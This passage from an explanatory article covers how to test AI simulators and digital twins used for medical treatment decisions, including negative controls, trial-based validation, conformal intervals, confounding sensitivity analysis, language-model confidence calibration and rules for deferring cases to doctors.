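Cornish and colleagues show that a simpler check, comparing Pulse's output with the outcomes of patients who actually got the same doses, can mislead. In one comparison of bicarbonate levels, the test rejected Pulse's output even though its average was close to the real patients' average. In another, the averages were further apart, but the test did not reject the output. A small gap can be decisive if nearly everyone in the group got the treatment, while a large gap may not be evidence of error if few did.

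Four hours is also a short time compared with a year of monthly drug decisions. If only 7% of similar patients followed the heart patient's plan for that year, Manski's range would be 93 points wide. The method also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the records and respond similarly to treatment.

### Hiding the drug from the simulator

Another way to find errors in a simulator is a *negative control*, a test in which a sound method should find no effect. For example, a developer could simulate the same tablet under two brand names. Any difference between the predicted outcomes would be an error.

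Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, uses a related idea on 7,207 registered drug trials. The simulators had to predict the difference in outcome between a trial's treated group and its comparison group. A model can get many of these roughly right without knowing anything about the drug, because the disease, the outcome measure and the type of comparison already say a lot about the likely result. Koyun therefore ran each simulator with and without the information that identifies the drug, and calculated:

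interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the drug shown) / (squared error with the drug hidden)

The table covers 878 comparisons from trials that posted their results in 2023 or later. The middle columns show how much of the error each simulator removed, compared with always predicting the average result.

| Simulator | Error removed, drug hidden | Error removed, drug shown | Interventional skill |
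|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the trial registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |

The model trained on the registry did better when it didn't know which drug the trial was testing. Someone who saw only the results with the drug shown would miss this and might conclude that all four models could predict treatment effects. Sonnet 5 did use the information about the drug. When Koyun swapped the two groups, Sonnet's predicted difference changed sign in 86% of cases, compared with 7% for the registry model. When Koyun replaced the drug with an unrelated one, such as an allergy tablet in a trial on heart disease or diabetes, Sonnet's predictions were worse than when no drug was named.

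These scores probably understate what the models know about drugs, because the rest of a trial's description often reveals the drug. Haiku guessed the hidden drug's class 45% of the time. On the other hand, the language models may have seen some of the trial results during training. Koyun could check this only for Llama, using 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. Llama's skill on these was 0.01, but with so few trials the true figure could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.12.

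A developer could remove the care plan from the inputs to the heart patient's simulator in the same way. If the predictions were just as accurate without it, there would be little evidence for the eight-point lead. A drop in accuracy would be less informative in everyday records than in trials, because in everyday records the plan also indicates how ill the patient was when her doctor chose it.

### Checking against randomised trials

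The most direct test is to simulate the patients in a randomised trial and compare the simulated effect with the real one. A single trial tests the simulator on only one question, so researchers need many trials to measure how large its errors usually are.

*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of unobserved outcomes against 37 trials of American job training programmes. Each participant's "twin" is a statistical prediction of what they would have earned without the training, based on the tax records of similar people who never enrolled. Subtracting this prediction from participants' actual earnings gives an estimate of the programme's effect. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the trial results.

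The twins were biased, but the team could work with this because they used the trials to estimate the bias's typical size. It was $1,717 a year after allowing for chance error. With chance error included, the twins' typical error was $2,073, slightly less than the $2,126 for the trials themselves, which compared far fewer people. Two older methods had typical biases of about $4,000 and $4,500 on the same trials. The improvement came from longer work histories combined with models flexible enough to use them.

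For a programme without a trial, Chetty and colleagues assume that the bias comes from the same distribution, which gives a margin of error of about $4,100 either way. The effects in the trials ranged from a loss of $1,188 to a gain of $27,303, so this is precise enough to distinguish very good programmes from poor ones. They consider the assumption credible only for similar programmes and participants, and they cite studies of online advertising and of programmes in developing countries where comparable methods were badly biased. (Chetty also leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.)

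A developer could do the same for the heart patient's simulator with enough trials of heart failure care. If the simulator's typical error across those trials were two percentage points, the margin would be about four points either way, and an eight-point lead would be fairly convincing for a plan picked in advance. If the typical error were five points, the margin would be about ten, and the lead could easily be an error. For the best-looking of nine alternatives, the developer would also need to shrink the lead to correct for the optimizer's curse.

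Language-model twins have done poorly on such comparisons so far. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) tested twins built from the Twin-2K-500 answers on two experiments, with 600 people each, about whether making organ donation or green energy the default leads more people to choose it. The twins gave substantially biased estimates of the effect.

Some drug developers use digital twins in trials that have no control group. Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that develops such twins, explain in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* that this requires assuming there are no unmeasured confounders, an assumption that a randomised trial does not need. Such a trial cannot test the twin's prediction of how the patients would have done without the drug, because it has no control patients to compare with.

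### Two simulators that no trial can tell apart

Even a perfect match with every trial leaves some claims untested. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, separates claims about outcomes under each treatment, which data can check at least in part, from claims about how the two outcomes go together in the same person, which data cannot check. The framework has five levels of testing:

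- **Level 0:** For each treatment, the simulated outcomes have the same overall distribution as those of real patients who got it.
- **Level 1:** They also match within groups of similar patients.
- **Level 2:** The simulator predicts individual patients' outcomes under the treatment they got.
- **Level 3:** Its treatment effects match those from a randomised trial or a comparably strong study.
- **Level 4:** It passes stress tests, such as finding no effect where the true effect is zero.

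An analyst who applies results from the first three levels to treatments a patient did not get has to assume that the simulator is about as accurate for those treatments. This assumption can easily be false. A simulator trained on the pneumonia records could pass all three levels for patients with asthma, who nearly all went to intensive care, and still be badly wrong about what would happen if they were sent home. Laudy regards level 3 as the most informative check on this assumption.

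Laudy gives an example of what a trial can't test. In it, patients score 6 on average with a treatment and 5 without it, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. In one simulator, people who do well with the treatment would nearly always have done well without it, and 87% benefit. In another, they would tend to have done badly without it, so only 61% benefit and the other 39% are worse off. Both simulators predict the same range of scores with the treatment and the same range without it, so no trial could show which is right. Laudy puts the share who benefit at between 60% and 100%, but the lower figure assumes that each person's two scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Without that assumption, the share could be as low as about 20%.

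An AI can produce such claims by accident. Suppose it simulates the heart patient's year many times in pairs, once under usual care and once under the new plan, and counts how often the plan changes the outcome. If both runs in a pair use the same random numbers, it might find that the plan helps her in 8% of pairs and harms her in none. If the runs are independent, as when a language model writes each future separately, the plan helps her in 23% of pairs and harms her in 15%. Only the handling of random numbers differs, and her simulated chance of a good outcome is 70% under usual care and 78% under the new plan in both cases. But a patient might react very differently to "it can't hurt you" and "there's a 15% chance it will hurt you".

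Laudy recommends reporting the full range of possibilities alongside any such figure, and notes that no simulator based on a language model has yet been tested at all the levels for a specific causal question.

### Pass, Fail or Indeterminate

Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, combine several kinds of test into one procedure. It gives a verdict on a single claim, never on a simulator as a whole. They distinguish nine classes of claim, which for the heart patient might be:

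| Class of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | How likely are patients like her to do well on the new plan? |
| Trajectory | How would their weight and kidney function change over the year? |
| Average effect | How much would the plan help heart failure patients overall? |
| Conditional average effect | How much would it help patients like her? |
| Individual effect | Would she herself do better on it than on usual care? |
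| Structural | How much of the benefit comes from taking pills more regularly? |
| Principal stratum | How much would it help people who would take their pills on either plan? |
| Attribution | Of those who return to hospital on usual care, how many would have stayed out on the new plan? |
| Policy value | Would switching every patient with a five-point lead do more good than usual care? |

Three kinds of evidence can partly test a simulator's predictions of unobserved outcomes. Data from real patients, including trial data, can support or contradict a causal claim. A second simulator can generate both futures of each virtual patient, so the twin's predictions can be checked against them, but the result holds only under the second simulator's assumptions. Clinical knowledge can rule out impossible results, such as the negative liver enzyme level in SepsisAgent's simulation, but it can't show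 what the unobserved outcome would have been.

The assessors write down the claim, the checks and the tolerances before they see any results. They also check whether the sources are independent. If the simulator was trained on a hospital's records, and the study that seems to confirm it used the same records, their agreement is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. The assessors remove or vary the shared source and see whether their verdict changes.

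Every claim must go through at least five checks: accuracy on observed outcomes, compatibility with causal evidence from patients, clinical plausibility, attempts at falsification, and the audit. A claim passes only if it passes every required check, and it fails if there is a confirmed failure on any of them. Otherwise the verdict is Indeterminate, with a code for the reason, such as insufficient evidence or unresolved assumptions.

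Take the claim that the new plan raises the chance of a good outcome by eight points for patients like her. Suppose the assessors allow a tolerance of one point, and her doctors decide beforehand that a benefit of two points or less would not justify switching. The verdict could then depend on a randomised trial in such patients:

| Benefit according to the trial (95% confidence interval) | With the tolerance added | Verdict on the eight-point claim |
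|---|---|---|
| 4 to 10 points | 3 to 11 | Pass, if it passes every other check |
| −2 to 10 points | −3 to 11 | Indeterminate: the plan may not be worth switching to |
| −3 to 2 points | −4 to 3 | Fail, unless uncertainty in the simulator's own estimate could explain the gap |

In the last case, even perfect calibration under usual care would not be enough to support the claim. Without a trial, Manski's range runs from −61 to 49 points, so the verdict would be Indeterminate. The claim that she herself would do better on the new plan stays Indeterminate even with a very large trial, unless the assessors can defend an assumption about how her outcome under usual care relates to her outcome on the new plan.

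The AI also claims that the new plan is the best of the ten, and testing this requires evidence about all of them. If good trials exist for only three of the alternatives, the assessors could register a narrower claim that compares those three with usual care. They would have to register it before the AI picks a plan, because otherwise they would be testing a figure that the AI chose for being high.

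Nobody has yet tested the procedure on a real digital twin. Farzi and colleagues give a hypothetical example about statins and dementia, in which the result depends heavily on judgement. The trial evidence, with the tolerance added, gives a range four points wide, and the claim passes. If the assessors had decided beforehand to accept a range no wider than three points, the claim would have been Indeterminate on the same evidence.

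"Indeterminate" may also be the most common verdict. If a claim had an 80% chance of passing each of the five checks, and the checks were independent, it would pass all of them only about a third of the time. Farzi and colleagues accept this and recommend collecting more evidence, narrowing the claim or not using it in care. Under the procedure, nobody can adjust the thresholds after seeing the results, though a hospital that has paid for a simulator may want to loosen them.

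## How should the AI state what it does not know?

Suppose the simulator learned from 200 people much like the heart patient, half on the new plan and half on usual care. A year later, 78 of the 100 on the new plan and 70 of the 100 on usual care were alive and out of hospital. If the AI told her, "You have a 78% chance of doing well on the new plan," she would probably take that as an established fact about herself. But the figure depends on a small number of patients, how the simulator works, and why doctors gave the new plan to some people and not others.

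### What a thousand simulated years leave out

Her year could differ from the AI's forecast for at least four reasons:

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Would more records of the same kind reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in her life | She catches flu in February | No |
| Too little data | Only 100 patients like her tried the new plan | Yes |
| A wrong model | The simulator assumes that a drug works equally well at every age | Not unless someone also changes the model |
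| Unmeasured confounding | Doctors gave the new plan to patients who looked sturdier, and didn't record this | No |

The 78% already reflects the role of chance. The other three sources affect whether 78% is the right figure. With 100 patients, for example, the margin of error from limited data alone is about eight points either way. For the difference between the plans it is about 12 points, so the eight-point lead could be anywhere from −4 to 20 points. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) points out that data can be scarce either because the records contain few people like the patient or because overlap is poor.

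Running the simulator many times reduces an AI's uncertainty only about the simulator's own output. If 780 of 1,000 simulated years go well, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 runs it falls to 0.8. But if the person's true chance of a good year is 63%, the estimate will stay near 78% however many runs the AI adds. Disagreement within an ensemble of simulators can reveal a shortage of data, but not an error that all of them share.

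### An interval for one person

The effect on her is hard to describe with an interval when the outcome is simply good or bad, because the effect can only be −1, 0 or 1. An interval is more informative for an outcome such as the number of days she spends at home over the next year.

*Conformal prediction* builds such intervals from a model's past errors. An analyst trains a model to predict days at home under usual care, tests it on 99 other patients and sorts its errors by size. If the next patient comes from the same population, the model's error for her is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. If that 95th error is 35 days and the model predicts 315 days for her, her interval is 280 to 350 days.

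The intervals for the new plan need an extra step, because the patients who received it may not be typical. If only one in ten patients with failing kidneys went on it, the analyst can give each of those who did a weight of ten, as in importance sampling. The intervals lose their guarantee without such an adjustment, according to *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025). *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) shows how to apply the weights, using a version of conformal inference in which the interval can be wider for some patients than for others.

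Suppose this gives her 300 to 360 days on the new plan. The interval for the plan's effect on her then runs from −50 days (300 − 350) to +80 days (360 − 280). Each of the two original intervals misses at most 5% of the time, so the combined one misses at most 10% of the time. The midpoints suggest that she would gain 15 days at home, but the interval includes a loss of 50 days. It is also wider than necessary, and Lei and Candès describe a second method that usually shortens it by learning from patients for whom one of the two outcomes is known.

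In a randomized trial where every patient keeps to the assigned treatment, the coverage guarantee holds for any number of patients and any prediction model, though a poor model produces wide intervals. With everyday records, coverage is only approximately right, and only if there is no hidden confounding and the analyst has accurately estimated either each patient's chance of getting the treatment or the spread of outcomes.

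Even then, "90%" describes an average over patients, and coverage can be much lower for some of them. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) measured this in *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*, using simulated data in which they knew every individual's true effect. One existing method with a 90% target covered 94.5% of the true effects overall but only 62.3% in the slice of cases where it did worst. Lei and Candès's method covered 87.3% overall and 57.9% in its worst slice. Coverage was lowest where effects varied most from person to person, which is where an individual interval would be most useful.

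Without further assumptions, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every type of patient only if some of its intervals are infinitely wide. Delbianco and Tohmé's alternative gives more weight to the errors of patients who resemble the current one. It raised coverage in the worst-covered slice of patients to 98% with intervals of similar length, but 4.7% of the intervals were infinite. To give a finite 95% interval for a plan, the method needs the equivalent of at least 19 closely similar patients on that plan. If there are fewer, the AI should tell the patient that it has too little data on people like her.

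### Allowing for what the records leave out

None of these intervals accounts for hidden confounding, but a *sensitivity analysis* does. The E-value for the vasopressin rule was one example. Another common measure, Γ (gamma), limits how far unrecorded facts could have shifted a patient's odds of getting the treatment. A Γ of 1 means they had no influence, while a Γ of 2 means they could have doubled or halved the odds.

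Half of the 200 patients went on the new plan, so their odds of getting it were 1 to 1. With a Γ of 2, what a doctor saw but did not record could have put a particular patient's odds anywhere from 1 to 2 up to 2 to 1. It follows that bad outcomes on the new plan could be up to twice as common among the patients who did not get it as among those who did, which means 44% instead of 22%. If everyone had gone on the plan, the success rate could then have been as low as 67%, halfway between 78% and 56%. The same calculation for usual care gives a range for the difference:

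| Γ | A patient's chance of getting the new plan, given everything her doctor knew | Benefit of the new plan, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 |
| 1.25 | 44% to 56% | 2 to 14 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | −2.5 to 19 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −10.5 to 28.5 |

The whole lead could disappear if unrecorded impressions had moved patients' chances of getting the plan from 50% to 42% or 58%, which is a Γ of about 1.36. These are worst cases, in which the impressions match the patients' outcomes as closely as Γ allows. But the table leaves out the 12-point margin of error from having only 200 patients.

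*Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) applies the same idea to intervals for individuals. For a chosen Γ, it finds the lowest and highest limits that any permitted pattern of confounding could produce. In simulations with a coverage target of 80%, ordinary intervals reached the target without hidden confounding but fell further below it as confounding grew, while the wider intervals stayed at or above it.

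The paper then used a survey of 1,107 Americans to estimate how eating a lot of fish affects the mercury in a person's blood. With a Γ of 1, most people in the test group had intervals entirely above zero, meaning that fish raised their mercury. With a Γ of 2, only some did. To judge which values were realistic, the researchers removed one recorded characteristic at a time, measured how much this changed people's estimated odds of eating a lot of fish, and settled on a plausible range of 1 to 3. An analyst could do the same for the heart patient by removing kidney function, for example. If that alone shifted the odds of getting the new plan by a factor of 1.5, it would be hard to argue that everything doctors left unrecorded shifted them by a factor of less than 1.36.

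The AI could also report how much confounding would be needed to explain away each person's effect. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) does this for students in a programme meant to change how they thought about learning, using Γ to measure the strength of confounding. For 7.2% of the students, only a Γ above 2 could explain away the evidence that the programme had helped them. For 80%, a Γ of 1.05 was enough, or there was no clear evidence even without confounding.

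Singling out the 7.2% is risky, however. If Γ is really no more than 2, the guarantee is that at most 10% of all students will be wrongly marked as having benefited. Since 7.2% is less than 10%, every one of those students could have been marked by mistake without violating the guarantee. Jin and colleagues left the problem of selected individuals to a later paper. An AI that shows patients only its most impressive individual predictions would have the same problem.

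### A fuller answer than "78%"

With this information, the AI could give the heart patient a more honest answer:

> "In our records, 78 of 100 patients like you did well for a year on the new plan, compared with 70 of 100 on usual care. With so few patients, the real difference could be anywhere from 4 fewer to 20 more in every 100. Doctors chose who got the new plan, and if they tended to choose stronger patients, it may be no better than what you have now. It also came out best of nine plans we compared, so its advantage is probably exaggerated. No trial has tested it, and a good trial could change this advice. Trouble with your current drugs could also change it, because that would be a reason to consider switching anyway."

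She now knows who the comparison group was, how wide the range is, what evidence is missing and what would change the advice. She can also discuss "could be no better" with her doctor, which is hard to do with 78% alone.

The longer answer only helps if she understands it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) summarises earlier research on this problem. Numbers are precise, but people who are less comfortable with numbers often misread them, and many doctors have trouble with risk estimates too. Words such as "likely" are easier to grasp, but people disagree widely about what they mean. Using both therefore seems sensible, because the number makes clear what the word means.

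People can also confuse how large a risk is with how sure the experts are. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1, its category for causes of cancer, and many people were alarmed. The classification meant that processed meat can cause cancer, not that it raises the risk by a lot. If the AI told the heart patient only that the new plan has a "high" chance of success, she could make a similar mistake and assume the evidence was strong as well.

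Admitting uncertainty seems to affect how people use an AI's answers. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which expressions of uncertainty in a language model's answers reduced people's overreliance on them. This is useful only if the model expresses uncertainty where its answers are more likely to be wrong.

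### Do a language model's words match the numbers?

In many systems, one program would calculate the 78% and a language model would explain it to the patient. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this second step with nine language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4. They gave each model 100 samples from an imaginary forecast of an event such as cancer or a severe drug reaction. The model had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe how likely the event was, and another phrase to describe how certain the forecast was.

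The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again. But their phrases often contradicted the order of the numbers, with a stronger phrase for a lower probability, for example. They did much worse at describing certainty than at describing likelihood. Giving them the correct summary figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, did not solve the problem. A system could therefore calculate a careful interval for the heart patient and then misstate it when putting it into words.

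Language models and people may also use the same word for different probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models put words for probability in much the same order as people do, but attach higher numbers to them. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 30% risk of kidney damage and the patient takes it to mean 15%, she would accept twice the risk she thinks she is accepting. A developer can avoid this by having the program insert the numbers and the language model explain them.

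### Can a language model judge its own answers?

People who ask a chatbot about their health usually have no separate simulator behind the answer, so the only available probability is the model's own confidence. Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. They then grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

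| Model | Correct answers | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. Overconfidence also varied by subject, from 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. A single figure for all medical questions could therefore make a model look safer than it is on prevention questions, which may be closer to what people ask at home.

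The companies have since released stronger models, and these results already look better than those for older or smaller models. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.124 at best). *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every open model it tested on medical images was overconfident, and that larger versions were no better. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that, in older text models, the probability a model internally assigned to its answer predicted accuracy better than the confidence it stated, but chatbot users don't normally see that probability.

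A patient's question may have no answer that anyone could know, unlike an exam question, which has a right answer among its options. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate such unanswerable questions in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 questions from the same exams. On the original versions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 81%. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer.

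GPT-5's average confidence did fall, to 69%. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" twice as often. The test is slightly unfair because the questions still contained enough information and only the right option was missing. A model that picked the closest remaining option was doing what exams usually reward. Still, this habit is dangerous when the heart patient asks whether she would do better on the new plan, because the correct answer may be "nobody can know that from these records".

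Another part of the study added warnings that some clinical details might be missing. The models' confidence barely changed, which the study counts as a failure. But the warnings removed no information and accuracy hardly changed either, so there was little reason for confidence to fall. A better test would remove a detail that matters, such as a patient's kidney function, and check whether the model becomes less confident.

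### Talking to a future self

The AI could also present a simulated future as a person, as in the future-selves experiment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues randomly assigned the 192 participants, each deciding between two options, A and B, to five conditions. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way. The others talked for at least seven minutes with an older self who had chosen A, one who had chosen B, both, or both plus a third who had chosen an option C that the system had invented. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, the third self might be a professor of bioengineering.

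| Whom participants met | Change in preference | With avatars | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self who chose A | To A | 7 of 38 (18%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |
| The self who chose B | To B | 6 of 39 (15%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| Both | To A or B | 13 of 38 (34%) | 4 of 37 (11%) |
| Both, and a self who chose C | To C | 8 of 40 (20%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |

Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that a single avatar pulls people towards its own option, but the evidence is weak. They report p-values of 0.068 and 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but a standard two-sided Fisher's test on the counts in the table gives about 0.31 and 0.11. The paper also gives two figures for the control group's moves to B, 5.3% and 2.7%, and only the second fits its other results. The findings for two and three avatars are firmer, though each depends on about a dozen people or fewer.

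About 21% of those who met both selves moved to A and 13% to B, so three times as many people changed their minds as in the control group. The experiment recorded only their preferences straight after the conversation, so we can't tell whether they chose better. Nobody suggested a third option to the control group, so a written sentence proposing option C, bioengineering, might have worked as well as a talking avatar.

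Poonsiriwong and colleagues defend the avatars as an aid to reflection. People are bad at predicting how they will feel about major changes and tend to overestimate how long a setback will hurt. Imagining a future in detail can correct some of this and bring up possibilities they had missed. Participants also rated the avatars' account of their achievements and sense of purpose above the avatars' realistic looks, which suggests that the content mattered more to them than the visuals. This is a reasonable case for using the method in a choice like law or medicine, where no database could supply a trustworthy percentage.

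The paper recommends showing several selves by default, letting users correct details that feel wrong, and reminding them that each avatar is "one possible future, not a prediction". But none of the five conditions tested whether such a reminder makes a difference, and it may not be enough. The avatar introduces itself as the user from thirty years ahead and offers to explain "how things turned out", in the user's own voice, so the conversation keeps implying that this future is what will happen. And someone who fully accepts that a future is invented may still prefer it because it is easier to picture than the alternatives.

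The system also told the language model to show how each choice could lead to a good life. Giving every option an avatar treats the options equally but doesn't show how likely each outcome is. If the heart patient met one self who had thrived on the new plan and another who had thrived on usual care, she would learn nothing about the 22 in 100 patients on the new plan and the 30 in 100 on usual care who did badly. Adding one unhappy self for each plan would make good and bad outcomes look equally likely. To match the records, 22 of every 100 selves on the new plan would need to have gone back to hospital or died, and those who had died could not talk to her.

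## When should the AI hold back and hand the decision over?

If an AI can't tell whether the new plan would help the heart patient, it can withhold its advice and hand the decision over to her doctor. Researchers call this *deferral*. In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to choose which cases to hand over.

### Who would do better with this case?

Imagine a router that looks at a patient's recorded characteristics, x, and either lets the AI's choice stand or gives the case to a person. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, it should hand the case over when:

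L_person(x) + c < L_AI(x)

For patients like this one, L_AI(x) is the expected loss if the AI chooses, L_person(x) is the expected loss if the person chooses, and c is the cost of the person's time.

A simpler rule depends only on the AI. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow, in which a program abstains whenever its risk of error exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. That makes sense if abstaining is equally harmful in every case, but a doctor who takes over handles some cases much better than others.

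Suppose the AI and a doctor each choose plans for the same 200 patients:

| Patients | Wrong choices by the AI | Wrong choices by the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a common kind of heart failure | 10 | 4 |
| 100 with a rare kind | 40 | 45 |

Low confidence is a reason to hand a case over only if the person who receives it is likely to do better. With a fixed penalty of 20% for handing over a case, the simpler rule leaves the common cases to the AI, hands the rare ones to the doctor, and results in 55 wrong choices. The AI alone would make 50 and the doctor alone 49. If we ignore the doctor's time, a router that compares the two gives the common cases to the doctor and the rare ones to the AI, which results in 44. The doctor may do better with the common cases because she can see who is frail or lives alone, but she has met too few patients with the rare kind to judge them well.

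It is hard to estimate how well that person would do. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) point out that existing human decisions depend on factors missing from the data and rarely follow a clearly specified rule.

*A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a deferral policy as the average outcome when the AI's choice stands in the cases it keeps and the doctor's recorded choice stands in the rest. The records show how the doctors' choices turned out, so nobody has to simulate the results of handing a case back to usual practice. But this assumes that a doctor who receives a case from the AI will decide as doctors did before the AI arrived.

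### Recommending only when the interval excludes zero

The simplest causal rule comes from Jesson and colleagues. The AI calculates an interval for the effect of switching and makes a recommendation only if the interval excludes zero. If the interval for the new plan's gain among patients like her runs from −3 to +15 percentage points, the AI makes no recommendation, but if it runs from +2 to +12, the AI recommends the plan. An AI that used only its best guess would treat the two cases alike, because the midpoints are 6 and 7 points.

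Zero is not always the right cut-off. If her doctors had decided that a benefit of two points or less would not justify switching, the interval from +2 to +12 would narrowly fail, because its lower end is only +2. The AI would also have to correct the interval for the optimizer's curse before applying the rule, because the plan came out best of nine.

Jesson and colleagues' interval allows for both scarce data and hidden confounding. They tested it on IHDP, a standard dataset that combines real infants' characteristics with simulated outcomes. They hid one characteristic from the model and deferred the cases where it would take the least confounding for the interval to include zero. The more cases they deferred, the lower the model's error rate on the rest. Allowing only for scarce data reduced errors moderately, and allowing for both problems reduced them most. The paper plots these error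 rates but doesn't give exact figures. *B-Learner* (2023) repeated the test with a newer way of calculating the intervals, and its best version did about as well.

These curves leave out the cases the model handed over. Suppose an AI would choose wrongly for 20 of 100 patients. It hands the 40 hardest cases to a doctor and makes 6 errors among the other 60, so its error rate falls from 20% to 10%. If the doctor chooses wrongly for 16 of the 40, the total rises from 20 wrong choices to 22. The test is useful because it shows that the AI can identify cases it is likely to get wrong, but no expert took part.

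The rule also depends on how much hidden confounding the developer assumes. In another of Jesson and colleagues' simulations, where people got no treatment unless the interval clearly favoured it, assuming too much confounding made the policy overly cautious but did far less harm than assuming too little. When hidden factors could change the odds of treatment by a factor of 4.5, a policy set for only 1.65 had an error score of 3.99, compared with 0.13 for one set for the correct factor. When the true factor was 1.65, setting the policy for 4.5 raised the score only from 0.07 to 0.38.

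Caution also leaves more people without an answer. *B-Learner* used survey data on 9,915 Americans to estimate intervals for the effect of access to a workplace pension plan on their savings. Earlier studies had found a strong positive effect. If hidden factors could have changed people's odds of having access by a factor of about 1.8, roughly half of the intervals extended below zero. An AI that followed the rule would therefore have made no recommendation to about half of these people.

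### When the doctor can see what the records lack

Hidden confounding can be a sign that doctors know something useful, but the interval rule treats it only as a problem. Suppose half of the heart patients are frail, which doctors can see but the records don't show. On usual care, 70% of both groups do well. On the new plan, 80% of sturdy patients do well but only 60% of frail ones. If doctors give the plan only to sturdy patients, the records show 80% success on the plan and 70% on usual care. An AI that trusts these figures will recommend the plan to everyone, and 70% will do well, compared with 75% if it leaves the choice to the doctors.

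Ruijiang Gao and Mingzhang Yin built a method for teams of a clinician and an AI in which the clinician has information the AI lacks. According to Li and colleagues, it divides the work to get the best worst-case result across all the ways hidden factors could have influenced past treatment. It relies on importance weights, so a few unusual patients can make its results unstable.

Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask*, train a policy with three options: treat, don't treat, or defer. They first calculate the lowest and highest average outcome that each treatment could plausibly have for patients like this one. Each option then gets a cost:

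- **Treating or not treating:** the best that the other choice might achieve, minus the worst that this one might.
- **Deferring:** the worst that the treatment the doctor rejected might have achieved, minus the patient's actual outcome.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a patient's outcome would be between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it, where higher is better. The doctor treated the patient, and the outcome was 17. The loss is 15 − 8 = 7 for treating, 18 − 5 = 13 for not treating, and 5 − 17 = −12 for deferring to the doctor, so deferring has the lowest loss. If the outcome had been 9, the loss for deferring would have been −4. Li and colleagues object that the loss for deferring depends so much on one patient's luck, although some of that luck will average out over many patients.

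Li and colleagues' method does not use the individual outcome and instead measures how much the two ranges overlap. The ranges share 7 of the 13 points they cover together, so deferral scores 7/13, or 0.54. Treating scores 0.61 and not treating 0.39, based on the midpoints of the ranges and their combined width. The policy picks the option with the highest score, so it would treat this patient. The interval rule would make no recommendation, because the effect could be anywhere from −7 to +13. The three methods disagree about when to defer even when they use the same ranges. Li and colleagues' method is the least likely to defer, because one of the two treatment scores is always at least 0.5, so deferral can score highest only if the ranges share more than half of the span they cover.

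In Li and colleagues' simulations, their method came closer to the best possible policy than the main alternatives did at nearly every assumed level of confounding. But both papers used simulated patients and the IHDP dataset, where the researchers know each patient's outcome under both treatments. The simulated doctors could also have information that real doctors seldom have. In Ghoummaid and Shalit's simulation, the hidden factor was which treatment would give the patient the lower outcome, and it multiplied or divided the doctor's odds of treating by about 12.

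### Ruling out some plans and leaving the rest open

With ten plans, the AI doesn't have to choose between naming one and handing over the whole list. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, propose policies that recommend a set of treatments. Their simpler method finds the treatment with the highest lower limit and drops every treatment whose upper limit is below it. For three of the heart patient's plans, this might give:

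| Plan | Plausible chance of a good outcome | Does the AI keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 69% to 71% | No |
| Well-tested alternative | 73% to 77% | Yes |
| New plan | 68% to 88% | Yes |

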